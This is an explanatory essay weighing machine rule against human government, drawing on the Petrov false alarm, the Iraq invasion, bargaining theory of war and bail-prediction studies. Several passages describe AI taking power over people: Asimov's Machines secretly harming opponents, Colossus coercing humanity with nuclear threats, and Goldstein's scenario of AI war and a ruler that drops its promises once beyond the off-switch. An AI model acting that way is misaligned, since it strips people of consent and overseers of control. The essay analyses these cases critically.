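# Would AI judge human military and political decisions to be errors, and would machine rule be better than human rule?

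## The argument, the objection and the meaning of "error"

Machine rule, also called algocracy, is government in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes the decisions of state or sets the limits within which people make them. The idea had appeared in fiction by 1950. It combines two claims that people often fail to separate. The first is a prediction that a capable enough AI, given the facts about wars, budgets and treaties, would conclude that many of them were mistakes. The second is that a machine with better judgement ought to govern. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because giving good advice does not automatically give an adviser the right to govern.

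The popular argument for machine rule usually starts from disgust with politicians. In *Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Pellissier (2015) complained of scandals, corruption and stupidity in public life and asked whether AI could do better, while granting that most people would find machine decisions cold and mechanical. A calmer, more recent version comes from the comment thread under *Manny’s review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the book site Goodreads. The book argues against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A commenter imagines superintelligences running for President. Humans may run against them but have little chance, because everyone can see that they would do the job worse and more slowly. The commenter then showed the thread to a language model (an AI system trained on text that answers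 in text, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok). The model's reply was that deciding well does not make a system democratic, and that a ruler nobody could question or replace would look like a dictator.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the case for machine rule runs as follows.

1. An AI would reason without bias or emotion.
2. Reasoning in that way, it would find that many military and political decisions were mistaken.
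3. Whoever makes fewer mistakes should rule.

The conclusion that an AI should rule doesn't quite follow, because an AI could be good at finding other people's mistakes without being good at avoiding its own. A film critic, for example, can spot a bad scene without being able to direct a good one. So the argument also needs the claim that the AI would make fewer errors than people do once it was making the decisions itself, and nothing in the list supplies that claim.

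Each of the listed steps can also fail. An AI may carry biases from its training, or reason perfectly from false information. "Mistaken" can mean at least three things, and in one of those senses the machine's verdict depends on a moral standard that logic alone does not provide. A ruler who makes fewer errors may still lack legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, which is separate from ruling well.

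The opening premise is much more plausible about emotion than about bias. As far as anyone knows, a computer has no career to protect and feels no anger at an enemy. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, which contains their prejudices, national viewpoints and errors, and its developers then train it further towards the answers they prefer. A lack of emotion also doesn't mean a lack of goals, since a system that ranks one policy above another needs some criterion for ranking them.

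### Valid reasoning from a false alarm

Even without the bias, the machine would still depend on the information it received. The best-known example comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in the bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system. The screens showed an American missile launch, then four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that the system rated the detection as "high reliability".

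The inference behind the alarm was valid, but its input was false. The inference ran: if the satellites detect launches, the United States has attacked; they have detected launches; so the United States has attacked. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

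Petrov could give reasons for judging the alarm false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real American attack. The detection system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had picked up nothing, even after several minutes. A calculation with invented figures shows how much such doubts can matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a malfunction that produces an alarm like this one is 1 in 1,000. Even if a real attack always set off the alarm, the probability that this alarm is genuine would be 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001), or about 1%. If only one real attack in a hundred would open with as few as five missiles, the probability drops to about 0.01%. The alarm is probably false even though malfunctions are rare, because nuclear attacks are much rarer.

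The popular moral that one man's intuition beat the computer and saved the world is overstated. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, points out that launch alerts went up the chain of command automatically, that false alarms were fairly common, and that Petrov could neither order a retaliatory strike nor stop one. He says nobody would have launched on that information. RFE/RL reports that Russia's mission to the United Nations later made a similar point, saying that any decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several independent systems. But Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, recalled a leadership so afraid of an American first strike that it might have wanted to strike first.

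The episode is a limited problem for the case for machine rule. Engineers could have programmed Oko to weigh the size of the salvo and the silence of the radar, so the episode does not show that people generally judge better than machines. It does show that an unbiased system can still go wrong when its input is bad. It also complicates the assumption that emotion only gets in the way, since Petrov partly credited "a funny feeling in my gut".

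### Three kinds of error

If the Soviet leadership had retaliated that night, it would have made a *factual error*, which is a decision that rests on a false belief or a bad forecast. An *instrumental error* is a decision that serves the decider's own goals worse than an available alternative would have, and it can occur even when the decider has the facts right. A *value error* is a decision whose goals are wrong by some moral standard, however well it serves them.

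A bad outcome alone proves none of these. A general who correctly estimates a 70% chance of success and then loses has had bad luck. A fair judge, human or machine, would have to consider what the general could have known beforehand.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A government is considering a war that it expects to save 3,000 of its citizens from later attacks but kill 500 of its soldiers and 10,000 foreign civilians. Everyone accepts these forecasts and agrees to judge the war by subtracting lives lost from lives saved.

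| Whose lives count | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 3,000 − 500 | +2,500 |
| Everyone, equally | 3,000 − 500 − 10,000 | −7,500 |

The facts and the logic are the same in both rows, but the verdicts are opposite. In general the result is 3,000 − 500 − 10,000w, where w is the weight a foreign civilian's life receives relative to a citizen's. The war breaks even at w = 0.25, so a calculating machine would recommend it below that value and call it a mistake above it. More computing power would not determine w, because w is not a fact about the war.

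If the war would really save only 300 citizens, not the forecast 3,000, the citizens-only result is 300 − 500 = −200, and the government has made a factual error that should matter even to a minister who counts only citizens. If the original forecasts are right but a blockade would save the same 3,000 citizens and lose only 100 soldiers, the citizens-only result for the blockade is +2,900, so choosing the war is an instrumental error. A machine could point out either error without taking a view on how much foreign lives count.

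Adding up lives is itself a moral choice. Someone who thinks a state may never knowingly kill bystanders to protect its own people would reject the war even if it killed 100 foreigners and saved 3,000 citizens. Someone who gives great weight to a nation's right to defend itself might accept the war despite a net loss of 7,500 lives.

The argument for machine rule relies heavily on this ambiguity. The prediction that an AI would catch many factual and instrumental errors is fairly modest and seems plausible. But correcting those errors would help a government get what it already wants, and could just as well make a bad war more efficient. People are usually more excited by the prediction that the machine would condemn the war itself. That is a claim about value, and evidence that an AI would catch factual and instrumental errors does not support it.

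### How much could a perfect reasoner foresee?

Even the modest prediction has a limit, because calling a decision a factual or instrumental error requires some idea of what the alternatives would have led to, and some futures can't be predicted by anyone. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error grows tenfold every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only two days, and measuring a hundred times more precisely extends it by four. Their standard example is weather, where detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical averages after about ten days. Since no instrument is perfectly precise, even unlimited intelligence would not remove the limit. They think chaos in the brain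 probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable too, though they treat this as an open scientific question.

Readers of their essay objected that prediction is only part of what intelligence is for. People cope with weather they cannot forecast by building for a range of conditions, and a good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. Another reader noted that an AI could be far from omniscient and still greatly exceed human ability.

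Both objections seem right, and they help the case for machine rule in one respect, because a machine need not foresee everything to make fewer mistakes than a cabinet of ministers. They do much less to support a machine's verdicts on past decisions. Nobody can rerun a decade without a particular war, so an honest machine would often have to give a highly uncertain verdict or decline to give one. How often is unclear, because Heninger and Johnson do not show that wars and elections are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

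### Would a better reasoner find better goals?

Defenders of machine rule could say that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out the right value of w in the war example for itself. The main argument against this is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), on which a possible agent could sit at nearly any point. In his deliberately silly examples, a superintelligence's sole aim could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

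Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Such skill can be used for any end. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man might still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

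The idea goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about the suffering a war causes, and even come to believe that the war is wrong, without acquiring any motive to prevent it. Bostrom uses Hume's view to support the thesis, but thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough standing desire could override any beliefs that do motivate, or very high intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

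Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can reply that a good enough reasoner should discover moral truths, as it would discover mathematical ones. If fully understanding a moral truth also brings some motivation to act on it, then a brilliant mind could not stay devoted to counting sand, and a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty. On this view, it is quite reasonable to claim that a superior AI would condemn unjust wars, because it would see that they are wrong.

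Bostrom grants the moral realist that there may be moral truths, and that perhaps nobody who fully grasps them can ignore them. He replies that an agent could still be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Critics object that if "intelligence" means only skill at getting what one wants, its independence from what one wants follows almost from the definition, and Bostrom has said little about reasoners who are intelligent in a richer sense. Bostrom defends the narrow definition on practical grounds. Someone who wants to know what a powerful system will do should care about its planning ability, and a system that fails every standard of moral wisdom can still have enormous influence on the world.

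The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a note that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. It therefore gives no reason to expect that an actual AI would approve of wars. It does mean that we cannot infer that a machine has the right goals from the fact that it is very intelligent. The realist can restore that inference only by showing that the particular machine in office has the moral faculty as well as the planning skill. It is hard to see how the machine's subjects could check this, since they would have to know the moral truths already or take the machine's word for them.

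Even if the realist is right, a machine with the correct ethics might well judge human wars to be errors and, by the same standard, judge most of human life to be an error too. Wood (2024), in *Superintelligence and ethics*, imagines an anthropologist living among a remote people who sacrifice children each spring. She judges the custom by her own standards rather than deferring to their elders. Wood then puts a superintelligence in her place. It studies human morality and finds a ban on violence with an exception for "just wars", and a respect for conscious life with an exception for the animals people eat. Principles such as "life is precious" do not specify whose life is meant. People have applied them to families, tribes, nations and sometimes all of humanity, and a machine might apply them to every sentient creature, or in a way that gives humans no special place. Wood concludes that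 nobody should presuppose that a superintelligence would be kind.

### Three imagined rulers

Novelists described some of these possibilities before philosophers named them. The machines in their novels disagree because the novelists gave them different values.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called Machines run the world economy of 2052, and as Deseret News (2026) retells it, they have ended famine and unemployment. Then they start to make small mistakes. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, works out that the mistakes are deliberate and harm members of an anti-Machine movement. The Machines serve humanity as a whole and will secretly harm a few individuals for its sake.

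D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) begins with a President giving a computer irreversible control of the nuclear arsenal because it is logical and unemotional, which is almost word for word the argument's opening premise. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give in and the computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people. By the end Colossus assures its designer that people will learn to love it, and it enforces peace on the whole world by threatening nuclear attack, putting peace above consent and many human lives.

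Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) comes closest of the three to the prediction that an AI would recognize war as an error. The Pentagon builds Golem as a strategic computer, but as its intelligence grows it finds military thinking logically inconsistent and loses interest. It has no wish to govern anybody, and instead lectures on evolution and the human species before eventually falling silent. Curiosity is the one trait Lem said it shared with people. On Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, he acknowledges that many of the computer's opinions about the accidental origin of humankind are his own.

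Stories are not evidence of how real systems behave, but Lem's admission is a reminder that real machines, like fictional ones, are written by somebody.

### The operator objection

The main objection to machine rule is that it would put the machine's operator in power behind an appearance of neutrality. An operator is the person, company or state that trains, instructs or runs an AI system and can change what it does. An AI's verdicts depend on choices that its operator makes and can revise, so a machine that judges governments does so by standards its operator has set or allowed.

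The point holds even if machines have no wills of their own. In the online philosophy discussion *The (possible) Dangers of of AI Technology*, dclements (2023) argued that an AI without intentions is dangerous enough if a person with intentions can use it.

Operators can exercise this control by choosing the text a language model learns from and the answers that further training rewards. They can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. In the war example, one line telling the model to advance the interests of the nation's citizens could move w from 1 to 0, and a minister reading the recommendation might never see that line. Cases such as xAI's Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek give some evidence of how far operators steer their models.

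Making AI safer would not answer the objection. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend for it. If alignment works, the machine pursues the goals of whoever aligned it. Bostrom makes this point when he suggests that one way to predict a superintelligence is to know who will build it and what goals they want it to have. If alignment fails, the machine may escape its operator's control, but then it has goals that nobody chose. Wood's preferred safeguard, keeping superintelligence as a tool with no will of its own, has the same problem because someone would still decide how to use it.

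Still, the objection is more about power than about truth. A weather forecast can be right even if a company owns the model, and a government's own computer could correctly classify the government's war as a blunder. To discredit a particular verdict, a critic has to show that the operator's choices changed it. The objection does undercut the claim that the machine is a neutral judge outside politics, which the argument for machine rule relies on from its opening premise.

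## The 2003 invasion of Iraq and the standard by which a war is an error

On 20 March 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq. President George W. Bush's administration had argued that the country's ruler, Saddam Hussein, was developing weapons of mass destruction, possibly including nuclear ones, and might pass them to terrorists. The coalition toppled Saddam within weeks. Search teams then found no such weapons, and the occupation turned into years of insurgency and civil war.

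If a machine can recognize any war as a mistake, it should recognize the 2003 invasion of Iraq as one. But "the invasion was a mistake" combines separate judgements about the weapons, the costs, the goals and the morality of the war, and a perfect reasoner would be much surer of some than of others.

### Weapons, costs, goals and morals

The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was false. The Iraq Survey Group, the coalition's team of weapons specialists, searched the country after the invasion. It concluded in its final report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004, that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam hoped to revive his programmes once sanctions ended. The evidence therefore supported the fear of what Iraq might do one day better than it supported the claim that Iraq already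 had the weapons.

If the decision to invade rested on that belief, it was a factual error, however reasonable the belief was. People still dispute how reasonable it was. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that nobody in 2003 could responsibly have judged that the weapons programmes had ceased. The British public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot found in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. Both can be right, because a perfect reasoner with the evidence of early 2003 would have concluded that Iraq possibly still had weapons programmes, and would have estimated the probability.

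It is also unclear how far the decision to invade depended on the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Butt (2019) points out that the weapons were the main public argument for war, but this doesn't show that they mattered to the administration. If it invaded for some other reason, the absence of weapons embarrassed it but didn't mean it had been wrong about anything it cared about.

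The forecast of the aftermath was worse. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, lists the neglected cost of governing Iraq among the factors that contributed to the war. In his debate with Debs and Monteiro, he added that the administration had counted the war as effective if it removed Saddam, and had not considered the anarchy that might follow. He suspected that this omission was deliberate, because an honest estimate would have reduced public support for the war. If so, the administration misled the public rather than making a forecasting error, and it may have got what it wanted.

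A machine would need information about the administration's goals to judge whether the invasion was an instrumental error. The invasion succeeded in removing Saddam but did far worse at building a stable democracy without intolerable losses. A machine with access to every memo and diary could narrow down the possible goals, but officials in the same government wanted different things, and someone would still have to decide whose aims counted as the government's.

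The Chilcot inquiry estimated that at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009 as a result of the invasion and the instability that followed. Whether ending a murderous dictatorship could morally justify those deaths depends on how much foreign lives count and on whether a state may attack a country that has not attacked it.

### Judging by what people knew then

A machine judging the 2003 invasion would know how it turned out, and that makes fair judgement harder. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the events had ended, giving each group a different ending, and told other readers no ending at all. Then he asked how likely each ending had been, given the account. Readers who had been told an ending rated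 it as more likely, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

Outcome bias is closely related to hindsight bias, which distorts the estimate of what was foreseeable, but outcome bias can distort the verdict even when the judge knows the odds. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things and faced the same odds as when the patient lived.

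A language model could pick up hindsight bias from its training text, which contains two decades of writing about how badly the Iraq war went. If asked whether the invasion was foreseeably disastrous, the model may mostly repeat that writing. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before March 2003 and score its forecasts on many crises, including those that ended quietly.

But hindsight bias doesn't invalidate every criticism of the war. Tony Blair, the British prime minister who joined the invasion, told Chilcot's inquiry that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance. The inquiry disagreed, because officials had identified the risks of internal strife and regional instability before the war began. Critics who rely on such warnings are judging the decision as well as its result.

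### Why every war wastes something

Political scientists also have a general argument that all wars are failures, whoever starts them and however well they go. In the older view, a war could be worth fighting if the victor gained more than it lost. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining instead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard statement of this newer view.

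Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting does 10 worth of damage to each side, whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 and leaves B more than 30 is therefore better than war for both, which means any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

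In general, if p is A's expected share from fighting before costs (here 60), and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the combined cost of the war, here 20. Making A stronger moves the range without closing it. If A would win with probability 0.9, the range runs from 80 to 100, so B gets a worse deal but still has no reason to fight.

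Unless a state enjoys fighting for its own sake, every war looks wasteful in hindsight, even to its winner. If A fights and wins, it ends with 100 − 10 = 90, and B ends with −10. If B had handed over the prize instead, A would have had 100 and B 0, so each would have been 10 better off. The same holds, with the roles reversed, if B wins.

The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. The leaders must not prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. And the two sides must be able to divide the prize, or compensate each other with something else.

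Lake and Wan conclude that "war is always a failure". An AI that had learned this theory might judge every war in history to be a mistake, and it would be right in the sense that the two sides together had failed. But this doesn't show that either government chose badly, given what it knew and how far it could trust the other. Fearon notes that lawsuits pose a very similar problem. Two companies that spend a fortune on lawyers would both have done better to settle on the terms the court eventually imposed, yet the one that sued may have had no better option at the time.

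### How faultless reasoners can still fight

Even perfect reasoners can fail to reach a bargain if each has information the other lacks. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A believes it would win with probability 0.9, while B believes A would win with probability 0.4. A will demand at least 90 − 10 = 80, but B will concede at most 40 + 10 = 50, so no split satisfies both.

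Fearon argues that fully rational sides could not disagree like this if they had the same evidence. Each must therefore know something the other doesn't, for example about its weapons, plans or willingness to suffer. They would avoid a war by sharing what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and the other side knows this. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

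Sometimes a government also hides the truth about its military strength because revealing it would give up an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence about both armies, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could have shown Russia how it planned to win, but that would have made winning less likely.

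War can break out even when the two sides agree on who is likely to win. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A can't tell whether a war would cost B 10 or 35, and thinks each equally likely. B will concede up to 70 if its cost is 10, and up to 95 if its cost is 35. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If it demands 95, it has an even chance of getting 95 or a war worth 50 to it, which averages 72.5. A therefore does best by demanding 95, which carries a 50% risk of war. Asking B about its costs doesn't help, because B would claim the low figure either way.

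Other wars can start even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A is weak today and would win a war with probability 0.1, but it is growing fast and would win tomorrow with probability 0.9. A war today settles both periods, and each side loses 10 a single time from fighting it. B can therefore expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting now. If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most today's whole prize of 100. Tomorrow A could get 90 − 10 = 80 by force, so B can expect to keep at most 20. B would get at most 120 from peace, so it attacks.

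Both would rather split the 200, with 180 for B and 20 for A, than fight today, when A expects only 10 from a war. But A would then have to settle for 20 tomorrow, when it could take 80. A can promise to do so, but both sides know it would have good reason to break the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and uses it to give a less familiar explanation of preventive war. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked later, because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong.

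A large advantage in striking first can also leave no bargain that both sides would keep. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and A would win a war with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. If each side's losses from fighting equal 10, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, a total of 110. Fearon doubts that such cases are common in this pure form. Even the leaders of 1914, who greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking, did not reason that one side had to strike regardless of what the diplomats agreed.

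Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to share. Rivals could in principle toss a weighted coin for the prize, which would be less destructive than a war, but the loser might then fight anyway. Powell (2006) therefore argues that wars over indivisible prizes are really caused by commitment problems.

### Was Iraq a war of this kind?

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) extends the commitment argument to states that choose to arm. If a rival can see the arming, the threat of attack is enough to prevent it. If the arming might be secret, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, and sometimes it will attack a state that is not arming. Game Theory 101's *Why did the Iraq War happen?* calls such an attack an accidental preventive war, which looks silly in retrospect but can still be rational.

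On this account, the United States feared that it would be unable to act against a nuclear-armed Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made it less confident that it would detect such a threat in time. Debs and Monteiro can also explain why it did not attack North Korea, which, unlike Iraq, had a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage with conventional weapons, so a preventive war there would have been far more destructive. Its nuclear arms would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options against it.

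Lake accepts much of this, but thinks misperception was a major cause of the war. His article argues that each government deluded itself, and that Saddam could not signal clearly because he had several audiences. He wanted to look dangerous to Iran and to Iraq's own restive Shiite majority, who would also have heard any convincing admission of weakness he made to Washington. In the later debate Lake added that Bush's officials were not torn by uncertainty, as the theory requires, because they were sure that the weapons programme existed. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain whether Saddam was arming. In their view the misperceptions were real, but the war could have happened without them.

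Debs and Monteiro show that rational governments could have ended up in a war like this one but, as Lake pointed out, they don't show that these governments were rational. Their theory takes as given the estimates of how dangerous a nuclear Iraq would have been and how much it would cost the United States to prevent it, and the cost estimate was badly wrong. According to a commentary in Washington Monthly, occupying and democratizing Iraq was part of the plan from the start, so the administration could not treat the cost of occupation as an unlucky surprise.

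Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Iraq is secretly building a bomb, and that if it succeeded, the United States would suffer 1,000 units of harm. Invading would do the United States 50 units of harm and remove the danger for certain. Further inspections would do 5 units of harm, and the United States would then invade only if the inspectors found a programme.

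| Choice | Expected American loss |
|---|---|
| Never invade | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 |
| Invade at once | 50 |
| Inspect first, with inspectors who miss nothing | 5 + 0.10 × 50 = 10 |
| Inspect first, with inspectors who miss half of all secret programmes | 5 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 57.5 |

Invading at once is plainly an error with perfect inspectors but comes out slightly ahead with poor ones, which is roughly the situation Debs and Monteiro describe. If the harm from invasion is raised to 300 to include a long occupation, invading at once becomes three times as bad as never invading, even though the estimate of the danger is still 10%. Inspecting first is then the best option even with poor inspectors, at 5 + 0.05 × 300 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 70. On figures like these, the bad forecast of the aftermath did more harm than the mistake about weapons.

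A careful machine could also have corrected the administration's refrain that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is quoted in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* (2013), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber. A failed search is evidence of absence, though not proof. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a secret programme exists, and inspectors would find half of all such programmes. If they search and find nothing, the chance should fall to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%.

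The essay's main point is that the burden of proof shifts with a plan's purpose. Someone who proposes a plan to improve the world at the price of heavy losses has to show that it will work, but someone who proposes a plan with equal losses to avert a disaster can often make the sceptics prove that the disaster won't happen. A calculating machine would replace this shifting burden with a threshold. If an invasion would cause losses of 50 and the disaster losses of 1,000, war is better than doing nothing once the probability of the disaster exceeds 5%. If an occupation brings the war's total losses to 300, the threshold is 30%. The table counts only American losses, and adding Iraqi deaths would raise the threshold further. How far depends on how much weight those deaths are given, so deciding how much evidence a war requires involves a value judgement.

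### Who benefits, and what counts as rational

The analysis so far treats a state as a single person with one set of interests. Fearon does this deliberately, but says that a different mechanism is very important in practice: leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli modeled a version of this idea, measuring a leader's "political bias" by comparing the leader's share of the gains from war with the leader's share of the costs. They showed that a sufficiently biased leader may choose war even when the two countries could make a binding deal.

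In a variant of the first example, A still wins with probability 0.6, but its president bears only a tenth of the cost and would gain glory from victory worth another 25, which no treaty could provide. The president expects 0.6 × 125 − 1 = 74 from war, while B will concede at most 70. The president therefore fights, although the country expects only 50 from the war and could have had nearly 70 without it. The decision is good by the president's goals but an instrumental error by the population's, so a machine's advice would depend on whose goals it was asked to serve. Lake thinks domestic interest groups also contributed to the Iraq war.

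Scholars disagree about how often states blunder. In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most major foreign-policy decisions have been rational. They call a decision rational if leaders relied on a credible theory of how the world works and reached the decision through real deliberation, even if it ended in disaster. They count the invasion of Iraq among the exceptions because, in their view, it relied on implausible ideas about spreading democracy by force and the administration did not debate it properly.

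Their view weakens the popular picture of politicians as fools whom any clear-headed machine could correct, partly because it sets a modest standard for rationality. A decision can pass their test even if it rests on a credible theory that is false or poorly supported, and even if a better analyst with the same evidence would have decided differently. They also count Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as rational, which shows that the word implies little praise as they use it. An AI could agree with them about nearly every case and still find many decisions it would have improved.

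### What an AI adviser could remove

Machine advice looks most promising as a remedy for plain misjudgement. Fearon observes that if leaders reasoned well, an enemy's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning, since the enemy may know something they don't. He could not find a clear case of a government reasoning this way in a crisis. A competent machine would routinely make that adjustment. It could also require an estimate of what would happen after the enemy's capital fell. If Lake is right about Iraq, such an adviser might have prevented the war, provided that leaders had been willing to listen to it.

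Private information is harder to remove, because an AI adviser can't deduce everything the other side is hiding. Better surveillance would help, since states can deter arming that they can see. But the other side would have advisers too, and they could use the same skill to bluff more convincingly. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If bargaining fails because of what the two sides can't know about each other, outside observers usually can't know it either. A machine could therefore estimate which crises are dangerous, but often couldn't predict which would end in war.

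When states face a commitment problem, a better forecast can lead to war. In the two-period example, B attacks because it correctly foresees A's rise. If B had wrongly believed that A would stay weak, it would have had no reason to fight, so an adviser that told B the truth would have caused the war. The adviser might also find a way to avoid it. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, and that the great powers of earlier centuries sometimes arranged territorial compensation for this purpose. But the states have to accept the deal, and some kinds of power are difficult to hand over.

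Machine rule, unlike machine advice, might help solve commitment problems, which exist because no authority above states enforces their agreements. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. A machine that controlled every army could make A keep its promise. Colossus, the computer in Jones's novel, enforces peace this way. But a human world government with the same weapons could do so too, without being especially intelligent, because enforcement depends on power.

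A machine sheriff would also be a new party to bargain with. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a future in which AI systems have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks war would be a serious risk even if both sides reasoned well. They might disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. They might also find it hard to keep a war limited. Human enemies have sometimes respected obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians, without negotiating them. An AI may have no territory or civilians of its own, in which case it would gain nothing from a rule that protected them.

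Goldstein's biggest worry relevant to machine rule is the shift in power. AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, which would put people in the position of the declining state. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance, since agreeing to let an AI improve itself makes it stronger and agreeing to let people keep an off-switch makes it weaker. He suggests measuring what AI systems can do more accurately, limiting how fast they improve, making them more like people, and giving them a place in democratic institutions. His analysis doesn't cover a machine so powerful that it wouldn't need to bargain, and it gives no reason for optimism about one.

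A people considering a machine ruler would face the same commitment problem before any fighting began. While they can still switch the machine off, it has a strong incentive to promise to respect limits. Once it controls the army and the budget, it no longer needs their agreement. They would have some reason to trust its promise if its builders had reliably made it keep promises, but superior reasoning alone would not make it do so.

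## Bail rulings and geopolitical forecasts, where human error has been measured

Some of the best evidence that a machine can identify officials' errors comes from American bail hearings. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, without considering guilt or punishment. In New York State, the law requires the judge to predict only whether the defendant would come back to court. Court records later show whether each released defendant did.

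In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a later check, built a prediction algorithm on four-fifths of the rest and tested it on the remaining fifth, so that it couldn't do well by memorizing cases.

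The algorithm consists of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has missed a court date before, and assigns each group a probability. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by earlier trees, and the final prediction adds up the outputs of all the trees. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The algorithm predicted failure to appear in court, which the paper calls "crime" for short, so the paper's headline reductions in New York crime are reductions in missed court dates.

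Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The algorithm and the judges disagreed most about the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released from this group missed a court date.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of ranking all defendants by predicted risk and jailing the riskiest. If the policy jailed as many people as the judges did, it would reduce missed court dates by about 25%. If it allowed as many missed court dates as the judges did, it could jail 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, a reduction of about 42%. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, which counted re-arrests as well as missed court dates, the corresponding reductions were 19% and 25%.

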